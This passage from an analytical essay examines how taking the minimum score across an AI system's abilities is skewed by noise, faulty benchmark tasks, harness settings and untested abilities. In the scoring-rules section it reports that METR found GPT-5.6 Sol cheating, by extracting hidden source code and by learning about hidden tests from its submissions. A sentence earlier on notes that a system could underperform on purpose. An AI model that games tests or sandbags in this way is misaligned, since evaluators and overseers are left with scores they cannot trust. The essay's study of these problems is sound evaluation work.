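Some evaluators compare systems with each other instead of with people. They might divide each score by the best score any system has achieved. If a system scored 60% in mathematics and 70% in vision, and the best scores were 80% and 100%, its results would be 0.75 and 0.70. If a competitor then reached 95% in mathematics, the system's mathematics result would drop to 0.63, and its weakest ability would become mathematics instead of vision, even though the system had not changed. Welsch objects to using such scales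 to track progress because new observations can change the highest and lowest values they depend on.

The right scale depends partly on the purpose. Testing a claim that a system matches a well-educated adult requires comparing it with such adults. A company that wants to know how many invoices a system will misread would find percent correct on its own invoices more useful. *A Definition of AGI* mixes percent correct with human percentiles, so a 3 for speed and a 4 for vision are hard to rank.

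Roberts describes a cautious method that Sen proposed for cases where welfare is only partly comparable. It ranks one state of society above another only if every acceptable scale agrees, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. An evaluator could adopt the same rule and name a weakest ability only if every acceptable scale agrees on which it is. The system in the table would then have no weakest ability. If it had scored 5% in vision, with everything else unchanged, vision would be weakest on all four scales, and the remaining doubt would be whether the vision test was sound.

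## How measurement noise pulls the minimum down

An evaluator who tests a system on ten abilities and reports the lowest score will usually report a number below the system's true minimum, even if all ten tests are fair. Luck raises some scores and lowers others, and the lowest score is more likely to come from a test on which the system was unlucky.

### The proof

Let μ₁, …, μₖ be the true scores on k dimensions and X₁, …, Xₖ the measured scores. Suppose each test is unbiased, so that Xᵢ would average μᵢ over many repetitions. Let dimension j have the lowest true score.

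1. The lowest measured score can't be higher than the measured score on dimension j, so min(X₁, …, Xₖ) ≤ Xⱼ.
2. This holds in every repetition, so it also holds on average: E[min(X₁, …, Xₖ)] ≤ E[Xⱼ] = μⱼ.
3. Since μⱼ is the true minimum, the expected measured minimum is at most the true minimum.

The proof does not require the errors to be independent, equally large or normally distributed. If another dimension sometimes scores below dimension j, the measured minimum is too low on average. Otherwise the two sides are equal. The mean has no such bias, because an average of unbiased scores is unbiased.

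### Ten equal abilities

If a system's true score is 60% on each of ten dimensions and it answers 100 independent questions on each, the standard error of each measured score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The expected minimum is therefore 60 − 1.54 × 4.9, or about 52.5%. With 400 questions per dimension, it would be about 56.2%.

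Quadrupling the number of questions only halves the bias. Reducing the bias to one point would take about 5,700 questions per dimension, and more if the profile had more dimensions.

A perfectly even system would routinely produce a minimum of 52% beside a mean of 60%, so that gap is little evidence of a weak spot. The system's lowest score would fall below about 47% only one time in twenty, so a minimum would have to be around there to give much evidence of a real weakness.

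The size of the bias depends on how close the other abilities are to the weakest. With two abilities, each measured with a standard error of 4.9 points, the bias is 2.8 points if they are equal. It falls to 1.0 if the stronger one is 5 points ahead, to 0.2 if it is 10 points ahead, and to almost zero if it is 20 points ahead.

Noise lowers the measured minimum most for even profiles, the ones the minimum is supposed to reward. A system that scores 60% on all ten dimensions has a higher true minimum than one that scores 90% on nine and 54% on the tenth. But with 100 questions per dimension, the even system's measured minimum would average 52.5% and the uneven system's 54%, so the uneven system would come out ahead about 60% of the time.

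This kind of noise is unlikely to explain GPT-5's zero for memory storage, since its next-lowest domain scored 3 out of 10. If a later model fixed the memory problem but kept GPT-5's other scores, its four lowest domains would be within one point of each other, and which one scored lowest would depend much more on chance.

The bias is smaller when the tests share some of their error. For example, if the same strict grader marks all ten tests, all the scores drop together and their order changes less. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the bias in the ten-dimension example would be 5.3 points instead of 7.5.

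### Instability and the noisiest test

The minimum also varies more than the mean from one round of testing to the next. For ten equal, independent dimensions, its standard deviation is about 0.59 of one dimension's standard error, compared with 0.32 for the mean. With 100 questions per dimension, these are 2.9 points for the minimum and 1.5 for the mean. An evaluator would need about 3.4 times as many questions to make the minimum as steady as the mean.

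If one ability is far below the rest, the bias nearly disappears but the minimum becomes less stable. The minimum is then the score on that ability's test, with a standard error of 4.9 points. The standard error of the mean is still about 1.5 points.

The examples so far assume that all the tests are equally precise. In practice, some abilities are much more expensive to test than others, so evaluators may have thousands of questions for one and a few dozen for another. Suppose nine dimensions have true scores of 60 and standard errors of 1, which would take about 2,400 questions each. The tenth has a true score of 65 and a standard error of 10, which would take about 23 questions.

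The tenth ability is the system's strongest, but it gets the lowest measured score about 26% of the time, because its score often falls well below 58.5, where the lowest of the other nine usually lies. When it ranks lowest, its measured score averages 52.5, which is 12.5 points too low. A developer who trusted the result would spend money improving the system's best ability.

### The same bias in gaps between groups

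Fairness researchers often check whether a model is equally accurate for different groups of people, and many summarise the differences by the gap between the best and worst group. Noise pulls the lowest score down and pushes the highest up, so it widens the gap. In the example of ten equal dimensions with 100 questions each, the expected gap is 15 points although the true gap is zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined this gap and five other measures of inequality between groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups and set the model's true accuracy for each group. All six measures came out too high on average. The error grew as the groups became smaller, so a model could seem less fair across languages than across age bands only because the same people were split into more language groups.

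For one of the six measures, the variance between groups, the error can be calculated exactly. The expected variance of the measured scores equals the variance of the true scores plus the average squared standard error, so an evaluator can subtract that average to estimate the true variance. If ten measured scores have a variance of 30 and each has a standard error of 4.9, the squared standard error is 24. The estimated true variance is then 6, and most of the apparent unevenness in the profile would be noise.

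Correcting for noise can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest age band making up 0.1% of the test data. The model seemed clearly better at identifying high earners in some racial and age groups than in others, but after the correction the results were consistent with equal performance across groups.

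This gives an evaluator a sound way to ask whether a system's abilities differ at all. It does not give the lowest one.

### Why no correction removes the bias completely

Subtracting the bias from the minimum in the same way is difficult because the bias depends on the gaps between the true scores, which the evaluator doesn't know. In the ten-dimension example, the bias is 7.5 points if all the abilities are equal and close to zero if one is at 40%.

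No estimator, meaning any rule that turns measured scores into a guess at the true minimum, can fully remove this bias. Hirano and Porter (2009), in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals*, credit Blumenthal and Cohen (1968), in *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means*, with showing that no unbiased estimator exists for the smaller of two normal means. Estimating the larger mean is the same problem with the signs reversed.

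Suppose one ability's true score is fixed at 60 while the other's rises from 50 to 70. The true minimum rises point for point until it reaches 60, then stays there, so its graph has a sharp corner. Any estimator's average result is a weighted average over all the measured scores the system might get, and the weights shift smoothly as the true score rises. The graph of that average has no corner, so it cannot match the true minimum everywhere.

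The same reasoning works for tests marked right or wrong, without assuming a bell curve. The average result of any estimator is then a polynomial in the two true scores. Because the minimum is not a polynomial, no estimator can equal it on average for every pair of true scores.

Hirano and Porter extend the argument to large samples and to other quantities with a corner. Longer tests shrink the bias in percentage points but, near a tie, not relative to the standard error. In the ten-dimension example, the bias is 1.54 standard errors with either 100 or 400 questions. The published version, Hirano and Porter (2012), also shows that no estimator can fall below the true value exactly half the time near a tie.

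Making the bias extremely small, even without eliminating it, can make the variance very large. Doss and Sethuraman (1989), in *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate*, proved that if no unbiased estimator exists, any sequence of estimators whose bias shrinks to zero must have a variance that grows without limit. Past some point, an evaluator who keeps reducing bias gets an estimate too erratic to use.

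### The bootstrap near a tie

Many evaluators would use the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating bias and drawing error bars. The evaluator randomly draws 100 questions, with repeats allowed, from the 100 already used on a dimension, and recalculates the score. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator uses the spread of the scores to estimate how much the score would vary across fresh tests.

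The bootstrap works well for a mean but badly for a minimum when several abilities are nearly tied for lowest, because it treats the measured scores as the true ones. When ten abilities are all truly 60%, their measured scores typically run from about 52% to 68%. The bootstrap therefore starts from uneven scores, where the lowest has fewer others near it, and so it underestimates the minimum's downward bias.

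In this example, the bootstrap adds a second round of noise to the first, which multiplies the spread by √2, so the resampled minimum averages 60 − 1.54 × √2 × 4.9, or 49.3%. The bootstrap's estimate of the bias is the drop from 52.5% to 49.3%, or 3.1 points, when the true bias is 7.5. An evaluator who added the estimate back would report about 55.6% on average. For a typical set of ten measured scores, the usual 95% interval would run from about 42% to 56%, which excludes the true minimum of 60%.

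Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, proved a general version of this. When errors approach a normal distribution in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap works if and only if the quantity has no corner at the true values. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on picking the best treatment in a randomised experiment, concludes that the bootstrap needs adjusting only when the treatments' true means are equal. This advice is hard to follow because an evaluator rarely knows beforehand whether two abilities are tied.

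Lum and colleagues found that the second round of noise, which comes from bootstrap resampling, also distorted their variance measure. In a simulation with 100 equally large groups whose true accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance only 15.4% of the time. Subtracting the noise of the original test raised this to 67.6%, and subtracting the resampling noise as well raised it to 94.9%. Their method works because the variance is a smooth function of the scores.

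### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

The simplest partial remedy is to choose the weakest ability with one set of questions and measure it with another. An evaluator might choose it using the odd-numbered questions and report its score on the even-numbered ones. Bad luck on the odd-numbered questions can still affect which ability is chosen, but it can't lower that ability's reported score.

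Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used this method in *The Illusion of Robustness*, a study of how irrelevant text affects language models. They put long passages of made-up words before test questions and measured how much accuracy fell on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The questions correspond to the abilities in a profile. Because they had 20 answers to each question with the text and 20 without, the measured drops for individual questions were noisy, and picking the largest ones exaggerated the damage.

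They corrected for this as follows:

1. Divide each question's answers at random into two halves, keeping answers with the text and answers without it in both.
2. Use the first half to find the worst-affected tenth of the questions.
3. Use the second half to calculate the average drop on those questions.
4. Swap the halves, average the two results, and repeat the whole procedure over 200 random divisions.

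They also simulated an experiment in which the text had no effect, to estimate the size of the drop that noise alone would produce. The table gives three of their results in percentage points. MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam are sets of difficult academic questions.

| Model and question set | Drop, choosing and measuring on the same answers | Drop expected from noise alone | Drop, using separate halves |
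|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 20.6 | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.7 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3, MMLU-Pro | 56.5 | 9.2 | 51.8 |

The correction removed about 70% of the apparent damage to DeepSeek's model, but most of the damage to Mistral's was real. Without the correction, a reader would still have known that Mistral's model was the worst of the three, but not how slight the damage to DeepSeek's was.

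Splitting bases each score on half as many questions, so in the ten-dimension example the standard error rises from 4.9 to 6.9 points. Swapping the halves and averaging the results lowers it to about 5.5.

The more serious problem is that the method estimates the true score of whichever ability looked weakest on the first half. If that was the wrong ability, its true score is higher than the minimum. Suppose one ability has a true score of 55% and the other nine have 60%. With 50 questions per ability in each half, the evaluator would pick the weakest ability only about 26% of the time. The reported minimum would average 58.7%, or 3.7 points too high. The raw minimum from all the questions would average 51.4%, or 3.6 points too low.

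Reynolds demonstrated both effects on artificial data whose true values he had set. When he used the same trials to choose the worst-affected items and to measure them, the damage looked larger than it was. Choosing the items on one half of the trials and measuring them on the other removed this exaggeration, but the result then described a "noisily selected set" of items, which need not be the truly worst ones. He asks evaluators to say which of the two quantities they are reporting. The difference can be small. In one scenario, the worst tenth of items had a true expected loss of 0.80, and his estimate from swapped halves was 0.791.

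*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies repeated splitting to the opposite problem, in which developers try many versions of a system and report the score of the best one. A test question can affect that result twice, by influencing which version wins and by contributing to the winner's score. The paper's bootstrap for error bars therefore reweights whole questions and carries each one through both steps. Error bars for a split-sample minimum need to account for both effects too.

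### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves every measured score toward the average of the profile, by an amount that depends on how noisy the score is. The evaluator first estimates the variance of the true scores, for instance by the subtraction described above. Each score then keeps the following share of its distance from the average:

true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

If the true scores don't vary at all, the share is zero and every score moves to the average, which is correct for ten equal abilities. Shrinkage also handles the noisy tenth dimension well. If the evaluator knew that the true scores in that example had a variance of 2.5 and an average of 60.5, a measured 50 on the noisy test would become 60.2, because a score with a standard error of 10 keeps only about 2% of its distance from the average. A measured 59 on one of the precise tests would become 59.4, which is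 now the lower score.

Shrinkage does worst with a profile that has one real gap. If nine abilities are at 60% and one is at 40%, each with a standard error of 4.9 points, the average is 58%. The true variance is 40 and the noise variance is about 24, so each score keeps 40/64 of its distance from the average. A measured 40% becomes 46.8%, which hides about a third of the gap that the minimum was meant to expose.

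Another objection to shrinkage is that it lets strong abilities compensate slightly for weak ones, which the minimum is meant to prevent. The average includes the system's strong abilities, so a better mathematics score raises the reported score for vision. Supporters can reply that shrinkage corrects an estimate and does not reward the system, but the developer of a system with one real gap would still benefit from raising its other scores.

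### Adjusting each score for its precision

Economists face a similar problem when theory gives them several upper limits on some quantity. The quantity must lie below all of them, so the lowest limit is the one that counts, and they have to estimate it from noisy data. Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, point out that the lowest estimate tends to be too low and that uneven precision can badly distort it. Their solution is to adjust the estimates before taking the minimum:

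adjusted minimum = the lowest value of (measured score + m × standard error)

The multiplier m depends on how sure the evaluator wants to be. For ten independent tests, a multiplier of 1.50 gives a result at or above the true minimum at least half the time, and a multiplier of 2.57 does so at least 95% of the time. The impossibility results still allow one-sided guarantees like these.

With ten equal abilities at 60%, the multiplier of 1.50 raises the average minimum from 52.5% to 59.8%. It also makes the noisy test less likely to set the minimum. The precise scores each rise by 1.5 points and the noisy one by 15, so the chance that the strongest ability sets the minimum falls from 26% to about 2%.

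A multiplier suited to ten abilities nearly tied for weakest is too large if one ability is plainly the weakest. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore first drop the abilities that are clearly higher in the data, then calculate m from those that remain. If only one is left, the multiplier for the half-the-time guarantee is zero and the evaluator reports the measured score unadjusted.

The adjustment can also hide a weak ability if its test is imprecise. If the noisy dimension's true score were 50 instead of 65, making it the weakest, the raw minimum would identify it about 80% of the time, but the adjusted minimum only about 31%. An evaluator who uses this method should add questions to the least precise tests before ruling out a weakness there.

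A lower limit is simpler to get. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from each score and taking the lowest result gives a limit that is at or below the true minimum at least 95% of the time, however many dimensions there are. For ten equal abilities at 60%, with 100 questions each, the lower limit would average about 44% and the upper limit about 65%, which is a wide range after 1,000 questions.

### The corrections compared

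The table gives each method's average result for three profiles of ten abilities, with 100 questions per ability. The evaluator using shrinkage is assumed to know the variance of the true scores. The evaluator adjusting for precision uses a multiplier of 1.50 and drops no dimensions.

| True scores | True minimum | Measured minimum | Separate halves | Shrinkage | Adjusted for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
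| All ten at 60 | 60 | 52.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| One at 55, nine at 60 | 55 | 51.4 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| One at 40, nine at 60 | 40 | 40.0 | 42.3 | 46.7 | 47.3 |

All three corrections work well when the abilities are equal, and none is needed when one ability is far behind. When the weakest ability is only slightly behind, the corrections overestimate the true minimum by about as much as the raw minimum underestimates it. A gap of 5 points is roughly one standard error here, which is too small to detect reliably with any of these methods.

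More data would help most in that case, and the extra questions don't have to cover every ability. An evaluator could use the first round to find the three or four abilities that might be weakest, then write several hundred new questions for each. If the second-round scores came only from the new questions, bad luck in the first round could not lower them. The evaluator would still have to choose the lowest of those scores, but from fewer candidates and with smaller standard errors.

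## When the lowest score reflects a faulty test

Extra questions reduce random error, but they don't fix a test that marks right answers wrong. Suppose a system can solve 90% of tasks of some kind, but 30% of the test's tasks are graded so that every correct solution fails. The system's expected score is 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. Increasing the test from 100 tasks to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 5 points to about half a point, but the expected score is still 63%.

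The statistical corrections for the minimum would not bring the estimate closer to 90% either, because they all aim at the 63%.

### Why the minimum picks out faults that lower scores

The table shows an imaginary system's scores when one of its tests is faulty.

| Fault | Mathematics | Reading | Vision | Hearing | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 72.5 | 65 (hearing) |
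| Mathematics test 30 points too low | 50 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 50 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics test 15 points too high | 95 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 76.3 | 65 (hearing) |
| Hearing test 30 points too high | 80 | 75 | 70 | 95 | 80 | 70 (vision) |

A mathematics test that is too harsh makes the system's best ability look like its worst. If the test is too generous, the mean rises but the minimum doesn't change. An inflated score on the weakest ability does raise the minimum, but only up to the next-lowest score.

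Faults in both directions therefore don't cancel out in the minimum. Suppose a system's ability is 70% on each of ten dimensions, and each test independently has a 10% chance of reading 20 points too low and a 10% chance of reading 20 points too high. The mean is still 70% on average. But about two times in three, at least one test reads too low and the minimum is 50%, so the minimum averages 57%. A low minimum may be due to a faulty test rather than a weak ability. A system or its developer could also lower the minimum on purpose by underperforming on a single dimension.

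### Broken tasks in coding and mathematics tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes tests the model can't see. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

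Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required unimportant details, such as a function name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.

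OpenAI chose those tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks were faulty, which is 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which means that its training data included them, a problem researchers call contamination. Broken tasks therefore lower scores without setting a strict ceiling, and how much they lower a score depends partly on what the model has memorised. If two models were equally skilled at programming, the one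 that had seen fewer of the answers would get the lower score, and possibly the lower minimum.

These faults remained even though three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

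OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken (27.4%). Engineers who examined the same suspect tasks counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

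The best models had nevertheless gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on this benchmark in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. This is possible because some of the faults let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

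Faults that inflate scores are easy to miss in an audit that starts from failures. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. An evaluator who audits only the lowest score in a profile has the same problem. Each repair raises the minimum, while an inflated score elsewhere may still hide a weaker ability. Checking a sample of the system's successes on every dimension would make the audit fairer.

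Mathematics tests have had similar trouble. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems written by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of them. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

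Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board and the models' rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors therefore mattered little to someone who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics. The minimum is more sensitive to such errors, because a higher mathematics score can change which ability is weakest.

### How the test set-up changes a score

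A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its task, records its work and carries out its actions. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar puzzle games for itself, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

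The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, and when the record gets long, it summarises it. The table gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
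|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores on these games are 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second. If it scored 80% on every other ability in a profile, the games would be its lowest score with the first harness and its highest with the second.

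OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part of the record instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

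Neither harness is wrong. ARC Prize wants to compare all models under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI wants tests to use the settings its customers get. But the 62.7% isn't a pure measure of Astra's reasoning, because part of the shortfall comes from how the harness handles memory.

A profile can go wrong in the same way if its tests follow different policies. Suppose an evaluator tests reasoning with the developer's own memory software, then tests memory with every aid switched off. Memory may score lowest partly because its test was stricter. Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's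 best score was 62.7%.

### How scoring rules change a result

Even when everyone agrees on the tasks and the harness, evaluators have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time.

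Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same kind of harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
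|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | — |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

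A time horizon is measured in hours, so an evaluator can't rank it directly against a percentage for vision. A pass rule could instead require a horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. By the point estimates, Sol would fail if cheating counted as failure and pass under the other two treatments. If Sol met the requirement on every other ability, whether the whole system passed would depend on how the evaluator treated cheating on software tasks. Undetected cheating inflates a score instead of lowering it, and changes the minimum only if that score belonged to the weakest ability.

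### What a score of zero shows

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak systems all score at or near zero. The zeros for long-term memory storage may be an example. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both stayed below the framework's thresholds, but that does not show they were equally bad or that either had no ability. In their discussion, Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models as scoring "near 0%" on memory storage.

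In other domains too, a profile that lists only scores can show the same zero for different levels of ability. GPT-4 scored zero on auditory processing because it could not process sound at all. It also scored zero on reasoning, but Hendrycks and colleagues call its ability there "negligible", which suggests it had a little ability that earned no points.

A score of zero is also less certain than it looks, because the usual formula gives it a standard error of zero. A system that succeeds on 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of failing 100 in a row, and one that succeeds on 0.1% has a 90% chance. At the 95% confidence level, no successes in 100 tasks rules out only success rates above about 3%.

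If every system scores zero on one dimension, they all have the same minimum, so it cannot rank them. To separate them, testers would need easier tasks or partial credit. For memory storage, they could start with a 100-word story and an hour of other material, and work up to the framework's full task. Failing even the easiest version would be stronger evidence that a system lacked the ability.

Scores on a test can also rise quickly from near zero. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra scored 62.7% within weeks of that report.

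### Abilities that nobody tested

A missing score creates a different problem. Suppose a system's lowest score on ten tested abilities is 40%, and nobody has tested an eleventh. The minimum stays at 40% if the evaluator leaves out the eleventh ability, but falls to 0% if the evaluator enters a zero for it, whatever the other ten scores are.

The minimum for all eleven abilities lies between those two numbers, because an extra score can lower a minimum but never raise it. Leaving out an untested ability can therefore overstate the minimum. The missing score affects the mean less, since the mean must fall between 54.5% and 63.6%. Without the eleventh score, an evaluator can still say that the minimum is at most 40%.

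Some abilities rarely get tested. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) used an existing classification of human abilities to sort the 37 benchmarks that developers reported when launching Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The three tiers range from abilities that AI has largely mastered to those that AI researchers have rarely explored. Nearly all the benchmarks tested the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the ARC series that requires adapting to unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which tests social reasoning in customer support.

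The sorting is rough. Mineault and colleagues had GPT-5.2 do it, although they repeated the process 50 times to check that the results were stable. They also counted each benchmark only under the most advanced tier it tested.

Their explanation for the pattern matters more for the minimum than the exact count. They argue that AI improves fastest where training data and benchmarks are plentiful and stalls where both are scarce. If so, untested abilities are more likely to be weak than tested ones, and a minimum taken over the tested abilities will tend to be too high. They present this as a thesis, and only tests of the missing abilities could confirm it. Language is another possible gap. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English, so a profile based on them could miss poor performance in other languages.

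### A forecasting question with four conditions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. It opened in January 2020, and the answer depends on one system meeting several conditions. An older wording of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four:

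- The system reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on a test of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
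- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so a developer can't simply bundle four specialised programs. If the system scores 1 for each condition it meets and 0 for each it doesn't, its overall result is the minimum of the four scores. A system that meets three conditions therefore gets the same result as one that meets none.

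The limit on how many SAT exams a system can be trained on is outdated. It made sense as a way to stop a system from memorising the test, but developers now train models on so much public text that it probably includes ten or more SAT exams. OpenAI's contamination findings show how hard such exposure is to avoid. A model could answer every mathematics question correctly and still fail this condition because of its training data. Developers could filter the exams out, but they have little reason to do so for a forecasting question.

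The question was still open in July 2026. At the end of August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) was April 2027. Two months later, the page showed October 2027, and in July 2026 Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave August 2028. In about 11 months, the expected date had become 16 months later. We can't tell from these dates alone whether forecasters had become less optimistic about AI or had started to doubt that any system would satisfy the question's wording.

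The older rules offer a way around the problem. A credible statement from a system's developers can settle the question, and if people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. These three could overlook the limit on SAT exams, but if they applied it strictly, a system that met every other condition would not count as weakly general.

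## How the number and choice of dimensions change the minimum

Adding a test can lower the minimum score but never raise it, just as adding a fifth condition to the Metaculus question could not make it easier for a system to qualify. A long list of tests therefore tends to produce a lower minimum than a short one, even if the extra tests are no harder.

### How far the minimum falls as the list grows

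Suppose a system's scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each score has a 16% chance of falling more than one standard deviation below the mean. With ten scores, the chance that at least one falls that low is 82%.

The table gives the average lowest draw for lists of different lengths and applies these figures to an imaginary system whose true scores average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points across abilities. The last column adds measurement noise with a standard error of 4.9 points, as in a test of about 100 questions.

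| Number of dimensions | Average lowest of that many standard normal scores | Expected true minimum | Expected measured minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 | 54.4 | 53.7 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| 10 | −1.54 | 44.6 | 42.9 |
| 20 | −1.87 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 34.9 | 32.1 |

With five tests, this system's measured minimum would average 47%, and with twenty it would average 39%. A rival given twenty tests would have to be about 8 points better on every test to match this system's minimum on five. Each extra test lowers the average minimum by less as the list grows, but the minimum never settles at a fixed value.

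Real unevenness and noise both lower the measured minimum. Their variances add, so the total standard deviation here is √(10² + 4.9²), or 11.1 points. Noise alone would lower the minimum of ten equal abilities by 7.5 points, but on top of this much real unevenness it lowers the minimum by only another 1.7. Longer tests can remove those 1.7 points but not the 15.4 that come from real unevenness, so the number of dimensions would still affect the minimum even with perfect measurement.

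Real profiles may not follow a bell curve. If a system were good at 99 of 100 abilities and hopeless at the other, a random list of ten would include the hopeless one only 10% of the time. The system's minimum would then depend almost entirely on whether the evaluator happened to choose that ability.

### Abilities that rise and fall together

The calculation so far treats the abilities as unrelated, but people's mental abilities are correlated. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

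Put every ability on a scale where the population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose every pair of abilities has the same correlation, r. Each score can then be written as

score on ability i = √r × (shared part) + √(1 − r) × (part specific to ability i)

where all the parts are independent standard normal draws. The shared part raises or lowers the whole profile, so it has no effect on the gap between a person's average and their lowest score. Only the specific parts create that gap, and they are smaller by the factor √(1 − r). For ten abilities, the expected gap is 1.54 standard deviations when r is 0, 1.09 when it is 0.5 and 0.49 when it is 0.9. Correlated measurement errors reduce the bias in the minimum by the same factor.

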